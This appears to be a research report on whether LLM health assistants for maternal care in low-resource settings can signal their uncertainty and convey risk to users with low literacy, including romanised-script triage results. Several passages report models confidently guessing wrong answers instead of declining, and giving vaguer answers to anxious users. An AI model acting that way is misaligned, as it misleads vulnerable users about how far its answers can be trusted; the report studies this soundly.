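The stated numbers are more useful than this table suggests. They separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement did, with far fewer calls to the model. Their discrimination was 0.81 on SimpleQA, 0.74 on NQ-Open and 0.79 on PopQA, compared with 0.73, 0.71 and 0.81 for agreement. The numbers were on the wrong scale, but an operator with a few hundred checked answers could correct that. If replies marked 90% turn out to be right 70% of the time, the operator can treat a stated 90% as 70%.

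Almost any assistant will run on a model that has been through instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches it to follow requests. Terranova and colleagues found that this training made token probabilities and agreement better at telling right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of stated numbers and hedges. An operator should therefore not rely on calibration figures for the untuned version of a model, even if its name is almost the same.

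### Calibration in languages other than English

The models were better calibrated in English than in any other language, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. This was partly because they were more often right in English, but language still made a difference after Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A model working in another language may make more mistakes and give less warning of them. Discrimination worsened somewhat less outside English, and English was not significantly better than Hindi or German on that measure.

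The study's seven languages included Hindi but no other South Asian language and no African language. All seven have plenty of text for models to learn from. Terranova and colleagues expect overconfidence in languages with less text too, though it may be harder to measure there.

The same researchers also had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence, and asked native speakers to judge the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to express. Across 80 answers, English readers put the range at 39% to 61% on average, and Hindi readers at 39% to 68%. For the most doubtful answers, Hindi readers gave significantly higher figures than English readers. If that holds for health messages, a warning that an answer may be wrong would sound weaker in Hindi than in English.

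The evidence for this is thin. Ten people rated the English answers and seven rated the Hindi ones. The researchers had recruited ten for Hindi but dropped three who failed attention checks, and one way to fail was to rate a doubtful phrase above 60%. Someone who honestly read the Hindi phrase as fairly confident would have failed, so the real difference may be larger. It may also be smaller, because the model wrote the phrases separately in each language and its Hindi hedges may have been weaker. The raters were online workers who could also work in English, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a woman with low literacy in rural Bihar would understand the phrases.

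### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

A model's hedges could be useful even if the model used them differently from people. If its answers containing "perhaps" were consistently right 90% of the time, an operator could look the word up in a table and act accordingly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether such a table is possible for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by generating more answers and counting how many contradicted that sentence. They then averaged the confidence of the sentences containing each hedge.

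The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions. A table built from some of GPT-5's answers was off by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, when tested on other answers from the same set. When Liu and Cohan applied a table from one set to a different set, the error grew to 0.26. An operator would have to build the table from its own users' questions, and probably rebuild it when those questions changed.

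Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the confidence behind different hedges varied by only about 8% of its average. If that average were 80%, most of its hedges would stand for confidence between 74% and 86%, and the operator would learn almost nothing from "possibly" that they wouldn't learn from "probably". Larger models used hedges more consistently but distinguished less between them. When Liu and Cohan told models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the differences between hedges shrank further.

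The ranking of hedges from more to less sure carried over fairly well from one set of questions to another, but much of that came from the contrast between hedged and plain sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the plain sentences, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model. An operator can probably make some use of whether a reply contains a hedge, but should not read much into which hedge the model chose. The operator would need to check the original reply, because rewriting for length or translation may remove the hedge.

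### Calibration on medical questions

Boie and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties in a large set of multiple-choice exam questions and gave all 2,000 to six models. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with an ECE of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88.6% of the time and had the lowest ECE, 0.060. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, 0.127. Operators often choose small models to save money, and GPT-5-mini was only 2.5 points less accurate than GPT-5, but its ECE was almost half again as high, at 0.091.

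Calibration varied widely between specialties. The mean ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Much of the advice a maternal health service sends out is preventive, although exam questions on the subject may be harder or more ambiguous than users' questions. Some of the measured error is noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave all 100 answers at 90% confidence would typically show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance.

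These results are good, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but the results depend on the form of the test. Some models were confidently wrong on Tahermazandarani and colleagues' altered exam questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports a similar pattern on clinical problems chosen to defeat routine reasoning. Earlier-generation o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models were often wrong but overconfident, with confidence measured by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. Agreement seems to be a poor sign of accuracy when a model has learned a habit that does not fit the case, because the model will apply the habit every time.

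### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model may have a usable sense of its own uncertainty and still answer everything. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, measures this directly with hard factual questions from health, law, business, science and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" counts the questions a model did not get right and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part:

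hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a guessing rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, the firm measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, and the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

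The 59% is a share of the questions the model failed to get right, not of all its answers. Even Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the test, had a similar rate. It got 79% right and had a net score of 67, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined or partly answered the other 9%, so its hallucination rate was roughly 57% of the questions it failed.

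The best model for a health service depends on what happens when the model declines to answer. A second model might get 60 questions in 100 right, get 2 wrong and decline 38. If a nurse can take those 38, this model is much safer than one that gets 79 right and 12 wrong. Without a nurse, 38 women get no answer, and some of them will ask somebody who knows less than either model.

Developers can also change how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose modestly. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the 59%. A model does not need much knowledge to have a low rate, since a small model, LFM3-1.7B, scored 8%. Because the test uses obscure facts, an assistant would presumably guess less often on common questions about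 pregnancy, such as one about swollen feet, though no study here has measured this.

### How well answers hold up in Kinyarwanda

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, on questions about typical patients that 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded in Kinyarwanda. Local doctors and nurses answered the same questions. Expert evaluators scored a random sample of the answers on 11 criteria, each out of five points.

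Four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower on 105 questions in Kinyarwanda than on the English questions, but still scored above the local clinicians. The fifth, Meditron, a model specialised in medicine, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The questions in the two languages were different, which may explain part of the small gap.

Models have improved greatly since then, and a drop of 0.15 points is small enough to make direct use of the language look reasonable, but an average score is weak evidence about rare dangerous replies. The evaluators also seem to have preferred full, structured answers, and they marked the clinicians down for leaving things out. A service limited to 160-character replies would lose some of that advantage.

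This study did not measure the model's confidence. A model can answer well in Kinyarwanda without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong, and Terranova and colleagues found that these two abilities do not always go together across languages. The study's prices suggest that an operator could afford to check confidence by sampling several answers to the same question. An answer in Kinyarwanda cost about $0.0044, so ten would cost between four and five cents. A nurse's answer was estimated at $3.80, which Rutunda and colleagues think is too high.

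### Answering only above a cut-off

The main practical use of a confidence signal is selective answering, in which the assistant replies only when its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise declines or hands over to a nurse. The operator then tracks coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right.

A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated assistant receives 1,000 questions. It answers 500 at 95% confidence and gets 475 right; 300 at 80% and gets 240 right; and 200 at 60% and gets 120 right.

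| Cut-off | Questions answered | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers sent | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 83.5% | 165 | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 89.4% | 85 | 120 |
| 95% | 500 | 95.0% | 25 | 360 |

Using a 95% cut-off instead of none withholds 140 wrong answers but also 360 right ones. Boie and colleagues describe the same trade-off for medical questions and conclude that no single cut-off is best everywhere.

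An operator can choose the cut-off by comparing costs. Let W be the harm of a wrong answer and H the cost of a handover, including the nurse's time and the user's wait. At confidence c, answering carries an expected harm of (1 − c) × W, so the assistant should answer when

(1 − c) × W < H, or c > 1 − H/W

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a handover, the cut-off for answering is 95% confidence. For a question about which vegetables contain iron, a wrong answer does little harm, so the cut-off can be much lower. The cut-off also falls at night, when a handover is worse because the user may wait until morning for a nurse. This is uncomfortable, but it follows from weighing the two harms. The cut-off for calling a case urgent is a separate choice.

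Selective answering depends more on discrimination than on calibration. Suppose the invented assistant reports 99%, 95% and 90% in place of 95%, 80% and 60%. It is badly overconfident, and a cut-off of 90% would let every answer through. But the order of its answers is unchanged, so an operator who tests it and sets the cut-off at 97% gets the results in the last row of the table. This does not work for an assistant that reports 85% for every answer, because no cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

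An operator should therefore set the cut-off using its own questions, separately for each language and main topic. A cut-off tuned on English answers would probably let more wrong answers through in Hindi. One tuned on all medical questions together would be too lax for preventive medicine, judging by Boie and colleagues' results.

### The symptom that nobody mentioned

All of this concerns whether the answer fits the question as asked. Exam questions normally contain every fact the answer depends on, but users often leave some out, as Bean and colleagues found. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier medical tests of confidence gave models complete information and did not examine how confidence changes as more facts arrive. Rutunda and colleagues trained health workers to include essentials such as the patient's age, but nurses still rejected 1,534 of 7,143 questions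 for faults such as too little information for a sound reply. The rejected questions may be the ones most like those real users ask.

The difference matters because an unmentioned symptom means different things in the two settings. A doctor who writes a case description usually notes when the patient's sight is normal, and if blurred sight is not among the symptoms listed, she probably does not have it. A woman who texts "my head aches and my feet are swollen" may have blurred sight and not have thought to mention it.

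As an invented example, suppose 1,000 women send that message, and 100 of them also have blurred sight. Of those 100, 50 have dangerously high blood pressure, as do 36 (4%) of the other 900. Now suppose 60 of the 100 don't mention their blurred sight. A model that learned from complete case descriptions treats all 960 women who didn't mention it as if they didn't have it, and gives each a 96% chance of being safe. But 66 of them have dangerously high blood pressure, so the correct figure is 93.1%.

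The calibration error is 0.029, half that of the best model in Boie and colleagues' test. An operator who checked calibration on real messages would be pleased with this result. But for the 60 women who left out their blurred sight, the chance of being safe is 50%, and the model puts it at 96%, as it does for everyone else. No confidence cut-off would identify these women, because their messages look exactly like the others.

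None of the four signals solves this, because all of them rely on the same incomplete message. Ten samples will mostly agree, the stated number will be high, and the reply may contain no hedge. A more accurate model could learn that leaving a symptom out of a text message is only weak evidence of not having it, and lower its confidence for all 960 women to 93%. That confidence would be accurate, but the assistant could identify the 60 only by asking the women about their sight.

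## Which words and numbers convey risk to people with low literacy or numeracy?

An assistant that has an accurate estimate of a risk must still express it in a way that someone with little schooling will understand. It could describe the 1–2% risk of seizures with pre-eclampsia as "rare", "small", "2%" or "2 women in 100", and these descriptions leave people with very different ideas of the danger.

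### What people understand by "rare" and "common"

Drug leaflets in the European Union use a fixed set of words for how often side effects occur. A "common" side effect, for example, affects at least 1% of patients but fewer than 10%. Patients read these words quite differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies in English. In most of them, lay people said what percentage a word stood for.

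| Word | Official EU meaning | Average reading | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 13–23% | 0–90% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 39–72% | 5–100% |
| Very likely | none | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

On average, people took "rare" to mean a risk at least 100 times as high as the official one, and they hardly distinguished "common" from "very common". Individual answers varied too widely for an operator to fix this by choosing different words, although the ranges of answers come from only four of the studies and a few odd answers can stretch a range. Someone who hears that one problem is "common" and another "rare" may not know which is more likely. Hindi readers may also take a doubtful phrase as more confident than English readers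 do, so translation can shift the meaning further.

In trials, people thought side effects were more likely when a leaflet gave their frequency in words instead of numbers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet about a drug and then estimated the chance of having a side effect. The leaflets gave its frequency either in the official words or as a number. Estimates were 35 percentage points higher with words for "common" side effects and 10 points higher for "rare" ones.

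Numbers reduced the error in people's risk estimates but did not remove it. Average estimates ranged from 2% to 20% among people who had seen a number and from 3% to 54% among those who had seen a word. In the trials that reported how many people could correctly repeat a number they had just read, only 9% to 50% did so. Büchter and colleagues suggest that low numeracy may explain some of this, but people may also think their own risk is higher than average.

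These errors affect decisions. People who saw numbers said they were more willing to take the drug than people who saw words, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale when the side effect was "common". A woman prescribed blood pressure tablets could stop taking them because an assistant told her that dizziness was common. Most of the drugs in the trials were imaginary, though, so the trials measured only what people said they would do.

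Doctors often avoid numbers because they expect patients to struggle with them. In one survey that Andreadis and colleagues cite, only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when they discussed screening tests. But in 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences researchers had measured, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. In one of the two exceptions, which is close to this report's setting, 53% of 81 mothers asked about newborn care preferred words. Most studies reported too little about their participants for Andreadis and colleagues to tell whether people with low numeracy had the same preferences.

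### Counting women instead of calculating percentages

Many writers call a risk expressed as a count of people, such as "3 in 100 women", a natural frequency. One advantage over a bare percentage is that it names the group. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues give an example in *Current best practice for using presenting numbers probabilities in patient decision aids*, part of an international set of standards. A doctor tells a patient that her antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. The patient may think that 30% of her own sexual encounters will go wrong, when the doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take the drug will have a sexual problem.

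Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviewed 316 articles on communicating health probabilities, uses "natural frequencies" more narrowly, only for a set of counts that all come from one group of people. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, one of the project's reports, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) explain that this definition resolves some findings that otherwise seem contradictory. These counts are most useful when someone has to combine several risks.

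Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, used such a set in an experiment with students. Of 100 women over 50, 4 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 3 of those 4, and also for 12 of the 96 women without cancer. That makes 15 positive results, of which 3 come from women with cancer, so a woman with a positive result has a 20% chance of having it. With percentages, the same answer takes a formula:

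(0.04 × 0.75) / (0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.125) = 0.20

Counting is easier because the counts already include how common the disease is, which people tend to forget when they work with percentages. The same method gives the 38% risk of a seizure for women with twitching limbs. Of 1,000 women with pre-eclampsia, about 20 will have a seizure, 6 of them after twitching limbs. About 10 of the other 980 will also have twitching limbs, so about 6 of the 16 women with twitching limbs will have a seizure.

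Most people find it hard to work out what a positive test result means, even from natural frequencies. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36.2% answered correctly when given natural frequencies and 21.6% when given odds and likelihood ratios, a format that some doctors use. The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller among students who had never seen such a problem. An assistant should therefore do the calculation itself and give only the result, as Bonner and colleagues advise for readers with low numeracy.

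For a single risk, the evidence does not clearly favor "3 in 100" over "3%". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, describes natural frequencies, such as "3 in 100", as consistently easier to understand. But Ancker and colleagues found five credible comparisons of percentages with frequencies, and none showed a difference in how large the risk seemed. Bonner and colleagues cite experiments in which frequencies made risks seem larger, especially to people with low numeracy. In *From numerical to empathy*, people gave higher estimates of small chances when shown percentages than when shown frequencies. Because these results conflict, the better reasons to choose "3 in 100 women" are that it names the group and that someone who never learned percentages at school may still be able to count.

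### Rules for a short message

Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, compared 1,119 findings from Making Numbers Meaningful with 35 recommendations in the international standards for decision aids. No finding contradicted a recommendation, but the evidence for many was thin. Strong evidence supported using the same denominator throughout and avoiding words such as "rare" and the form "1 in X".

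A risk written as "1 in 25" seems larger than the same risk written as "4 in 100". Of 22 credible findings on the "1 in" form, 16 showed this effect and six did not. The form also makes risks hard to compare, because the larger number means a smaller risk, as with 1 in 50 and 1 in 25. Comparing them is easier with a common denominator, as 2 in 100 and 4 in 100.

Small denominators are easier to understand and remember than large ones, so 100 is usually the best choice. If any risk in a comparison is below 1%, Bonner and colleagues suggest giving all the risks out of 1,000. A message could then compare 70 women in 1,000 with 3 in 1,000 without writing 0.3%. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study in which people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each extra digit after the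 decimal point.

A statement of risk also needs a time period. People tend to ignore the period when they judge a number, so a lifetime risk seems larger than a ten-year risk of the same disease. In pregnancy the period can be short and concrete, such as "this week" or "before the birth".

A message that compares two risks should give both, not just their ratio. In 1995, British doctors and the public learned from warning letters and news reports that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking it, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The increase was 0.014 percentage points, according to Büchter and colleagues. That is a rise from about 14 to about 28 in every 100,000 women.

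The message should also give the chance that something will not happen. In all 11 credible findings, people judged a treatment's benefits as more likely when researchers described the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. The evidence was weaker for harms such as side effects. In four of eight findings, people judged the harm as more likely when the message gave the chance of having it rather than the chance of avoiding it, and the other four showed no difference. Giving both numbers should reduce this effect, although that is an inference from studies that mostly compared one version with the other. Framing may matter less for comprehension. In the two trials in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, neither the framing nor the format of the numbers changed how well people understood the text.

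Researchers disagree about whether to add a word such as "common" to a number. In the University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks*, the numeracy researcher Ellen Peters recommends using both: "Headache is a common side effect and occurs in 7 percent of people." Bonner and colleagues warn that the combination may make people overestimate the risk, and one trial that Büchter and colleagues reviewed suggested that the word weakened the effect of the number. Ancker and colleagues judged the evidence too inconsistent to resolve the question. It is probably safest to give the number first and add words only for information that the number doesn't convey, such as "this is not dangerous". Nobody in these reviews seems to have tested the order.

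If an assistant applied all these rules to Peters's example, assuming that her figure covers one month, it might write: "Of 100 women who take this pill for a month, 7 get a headache and 93 do not." This message has 76 characters, compared with 33 for "Headache is a common side effect." It fills nearly half of an SMS in the basic Latin alphabet and is slightly too long for one SMS in most other scripts. An operator who had to shorten it could more safely drop "and 93 do not" than the group or the time period.

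### The temptation to exaggerate

The formats that distort risk are also the ones most likely to change what people do. Of the formats Ancker and colleagues reviewed, only three had moderate or strong evidence of affecting health behaviour or intentions: "1 in X", framing, and anecdotes about people who had the problem. An operator that wants more women to have their blood pressure checked might reasonably ask why it should not use these formats.

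Bonner and colleagues rule out "1 in X" for decision aids, which are meant to be balanced, but accept that a different approach may suit a message meant to persuade. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, likewise argue that no format is best for every purpose. A short account of a woman who went to the clinic with a headache and turned out to have high blood pressure may be a fair way to explain why a check matters.

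Exaggerating risk does more harm when a family can afford only one trip for care. If every message exaggerates, the family can't tell which complaint justifies the bus fare. A message can firmly recommend an action and still give an accurate number for the risk.

### People with low literacy and numeracy

Many people have difficulty with numbers, even in rich countries. Bonner and colleagues report that 19% of adults across 23 OECD countries are at or below the lowest level of numeracy, at which people can count, sort and do basic arithmetic. The share is probably higher among women who use maternal health lines in rural Africa and South Asia.

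Most research on risk communication has not focused on people with low literacy or numeracy. McCaffery, Holmes-Rovner and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids*, found that only 3 of the decision aids in 97 trials explicitly addressed the needs of users with low health literacy. In 90% of the trials, the researchers reported neither the users' health literacy nor how hard the material was to read. More encouragingly, they found that in a study of a decision aid for prostate cancer, men with inadequate literacy gained 2.05 points on a ten-point knowledge test, compared with 1.27 for men with adequate literacy.

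McCaffery and colleagues also listed features that had improved understanding for people with low health literacy in at least one study:

- the essential information on its own, or first
- the same denominator for every risk
- natural frequencies to explain what a test result means
- numbers in tables or pictures instead of sentences
- numbers arranged so that a higher one is better, such as nurses per patient
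- video added to a spoken description of an illness

The first three features work in any text message, the fourth needs a picture or a wide screen, and the last needs a smartphone. The evidence is weak because only one study supports each feature, but the list overlaps with the rules from the larger reviews, which strengthens it a little.

In Colomé and colleagues' experiment, students who scored low on a short numeracy test found the information harder and thought breast cancer more likely than the other students did. Neither numeracy nor the format of the numbers affected whether students would recommend a mammogram to a friend. That depended mostly on how severe they thought the disease was and how worried they felt. Probability played a larger part for high blood pressure, which worried them less. A woman who is frightened about her baby may likewise pay little attention to the exact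 figure.

Leaving out numbers can make a risk seem higher. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women who received no figures rated the risk of hormone treatment for breast cancer at 7.34, compared with 6.44 for women who saw the figures as a picture. Women with low health literacy reported more negative feelings than the other women, whichever version they saw.

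Bonner and colleagues conjecture that a plain category such as "high risk", without a number, may suit a message that calls for a clear action. The message about the headache in the last trimester is an example, because the exact chance of pre-eclampsia would not change the advice. Numbers matter more when the choice depends on the size of the risk, as it does with side effects or a planned caesarean.

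### Chances in beans and stones

People in poor countries can generally answer questions about probability, according to *Measuring Subjective Expectations in Developing Countries*, a 2011 review by Delavande, Giné and McKenzie. Many researchers had assumed that people with little schooling could not. Economists use such questions to learn what poor farmers and labourers expect to happen to their harvests and incomes. The review also found that people's answers helped to predict what they later did.

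The usual way to ask people about probabilities without percentages is to use objects. An interviewer might hand over ten beans and ask the respondent to set out none for something impossible, all ten for something certain, and a number in between for anything else. To describe a range of outcomes, such as next year's income, the respondent spreads the beans over boxes on a sheet of paper. In an experiment in India, Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2010) varied the number of beans, the box design and the question order. The answers changed very little, and using more beans and more boxes made them more accurate.

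This is the best evidence that people with little schooling can reason about chance, but the respondents were expressing their own beliefs, whereas a user of a health line has to understand someone else's estimate. They also had an interviewer beside them who could notice confusion and explain again.

A phone service could try something similar by asking a caller to pick up ten stones, imagine that each is a woman with her symptoms, and put one aside. The main limit is that ten stones cannot show a risk between zero and 10%, and many of the risks that matter in pregnancy are below 10%. Counting out 100 stones during a call is not practical.

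### What works without pictures

Pictures solve this problem on paper. An icon array is a grid of, for example, 100 small figures with 3 coloured in, so the reader sees both the 3 and the 97. Colomé and colleagues' students rated the breast cancer data 3.0 for difficulty on an eight-point scale when they saw icons and 4.1 when they read the numbers. Arrays have to include the uncoloured figures because, as Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence, people see a risk as larger when a picture shows only those affected.

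Simpler arrays may suit people who struggle with numbers. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a survey of 771 parents and 87 professionals, the most popular picture of risk was an array of 100 people, chosen by 36%. But those who answered no numeracy questions correctly preferred an array of ten. A text message could imitate that with a row of ten typed symbols, though the row couldn't show a risk smaller than 1 in 10.

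| Method | Plain SMS | Phone call | WhatsApp with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 in 100 women" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated time period | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both chances ("3 do, 97 do not") | Yes, at the cost of space | Yes, for a single risk | Yes |
| Table of several risks | No | No | Yes |
| Array of 100 figures | No | No | Yes |
| Ten beans or stones | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Possible in principle |

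Leaving out a picture may not matter much for a single risk. Ancker and colleagues' review includes ten findings on adding an icon array to a figure such as 4 in 100, and nearly all showed no change in how large or worrying the risk seemed. The missing picture matters more when a woman has to weigh several risks at once, since she would have to remember them all during a call or scroll between texts. An operator could limit each message to one risk or leave such comparisons to a nurse.

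### Letting the model choose the words

Even when the operator has chosen a format, an LLM usually writes the sentence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) describe a July test of how well nine models turn probabilities into words. They simulated 100 forecasts of events such as a flood, a cancer or a severe allergic reaction, each made up of 100 probability estimates. Estimates clustered around 5% meant that the event was unlikely and the forecast fairly certain, while widely scattered estimates meant that the forecast was uncertain.

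The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the certainty of the forecast. The researchers repeated each request ten times to check whether a model's answers were consistent. They also scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its phrases rose in step with the numbers, with a penalty for phrases it never used. They call this score "calibration", but it measures the order of the phrases, not how often the model is right.

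GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, was perfectly consistent and scored 0.96 on likelihood. The next best, a Qwen model, scored 0.78. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. The models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of the numbers. With a different statistical measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57, so the researchers' scoring method accounts for part of the failure. Six of the nine models were small, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4.

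Stating the likelihood and certainty of each forecast outright did not improve the scores, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the phrase rather than reading the data. All nine models also overstated likelihood compared with scales drawn up by experts, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly.

Matching an expert scale is a doubtful goal for this audience. The EU's labels for side effects are one such scale, and lay readers misjudge the frequency meant by "rare" by a factor of 100. A model could follow the scale perfectly and still mislead most of its readers.

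Jackson and colleagues (2025), cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, found that LLMs were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. This is worrying for a health line because a frightened woman might get a vaguer answer than a calm one who asked the same question.

An operator can avoid most of these problems by using prewritten sentences instead of letting the model choose the words. Clinicians can write one for each level of risk, native speakers can check them, and the software can insert the number. The model would still have to identify the right risk for the woman's situation, which is harder than phrasing it.

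### How far this evidence is from the users

Almost none of this research involved people like the woman with the headache. Of the 33 studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, 14 were from the UK, 12 from the US, 5 from Australia, and one each from Canada and Singapore. They excluded studies in languages other than English to avoid differences caused by translation. All ten trials in Büchter and colleagues' review came from the UK and used written leaflets. McCaffery and colleagues limited their health literacy search to developed countries, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the LLMs only in English.

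Making Numbers Meaningful set no language limit, but none of the ten types of comparison in its findings is between text messages and voice calls or between languages. Delavande and colleagues worked in poor countries, but they studied how people express expectations, not how they understand health messages. Even in Europe, the evidence was incomplete, so *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) based part of its advice to the EU's food safety agency on judgement.

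The advice to use one denominator probably carries over to messages in Hausa or Bengali, because comparing 2 in 100 with 4 in 100 is easier than comparing 1 in 50 with 1 in 25 in any language. The figures for "rare" and "common" do not carry over, because the nearest Hausa or Bengali word will have its own average and spread, and these reviews include no measurements of them.

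## What gets lost when messages are shortened, translated or spoken?

Studies of wording assume that people read the sentence as it was written, but messages to and from a phone assistant usually go through several conversions. A woman may type Telugu in Latin letters, or speak it and have software turn her speech into text. The model may draft its reply in English, and software may then shorten the reply to fit a text message, translate it and read it aloud. These conversions can drop a symptom from her message, or the "may" that made a sentence in the reply true.

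### Telugu in Latin letters

*Script Gap*, the study of messages to an Indian maternal health organisation, measured how writing Indian languages in Latin letters affects triage. One version covers 3,156 WhatsApp messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Of these, 1,791 were romanised, meaning that the user wrote a language other than English in Latin letters, often with improvised spelling. Another 1,042 were in the language's own script. Nine models sorted every message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information, using the same triage rules and list of emergency symptoms.

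Every model did worse on the romanised messages, typically by 5 to 12 points of F1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses messages that belong in a category or includes ones that don't. The gap depended on the language. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 84.8 on Hindi in its own script to 81.6 on romanised Hindi, but its score for Marathi fell from 78.6 to 61.4.

The five best models missed an average of 6.5% of emergencies in native script and 7.7% of those in romanised messages (typed in Latin letters), or about 12 more in every 1,000. They also labelled 13.5% of routine romanised messages "insufficient information", compared with 7.0% of those in native script. If a service passes messages with this label to nurses, the nurses will receive nearly twice the share of routine questions from women who type in Latin letters as from women who type in native script.

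The models often identified the meaning correctly but still chose the wrong label. One user asked in romanised Hindi what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month. GPT-4o's explanation described a general question with no symptoms, which fits "non-emergency", but it chose the label "insufficient information". When GPT-4o rewrote the romanised messages in native script before sorting them, its F1 rose from 75.3 to 80.1, close to the 81.3 it scored on messages that users had typed in native script. Translating the messages into English raised it only to 77.5. The improvement from changing the script makes it unlikely that people who use Latin letters simply ask harder questions, and it gives operators an easy partial fix.

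The labels treated as correct are uncertain. Three LLMs voted on each label after seeing the medical staff's reply, and the researchers checked this method on 300 messages that people with clinical backgrounds had labelled. The voting method correctly identified 86.8% of the emergencies but only 46.7% of the messages with too little information, the category that accounts for much of the difference between scripts. All three voting models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B, were also among the nine models tested.

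The researchers' projection of nearly 2 million extra errors is even rougher. They multiplied the 41 million people the organisation has reached since 2014 by the 56% share of romanised messages and the average F1 gap of 8.5 points. This assumes that each person sent one message and that each F1 point lost means one more error per hundred messages.

Romanised messages that mixed in English words scored 80.3 on average, compared with 70.4 for those that did not. Women who know the English words have probably had more schooling, so the least educated women may get the least reliable triage.

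### Errors in speech recognition

People who speak their messages don't have to spell, but this works only where software can transcribe their language. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes a farming assistant whose LLM could write Kikuyu, although no speech recognition existed for the language.

Researchers usually measure transcription with the word error rate:

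WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added and N the number the person said. Added words can push the rate above 100%.

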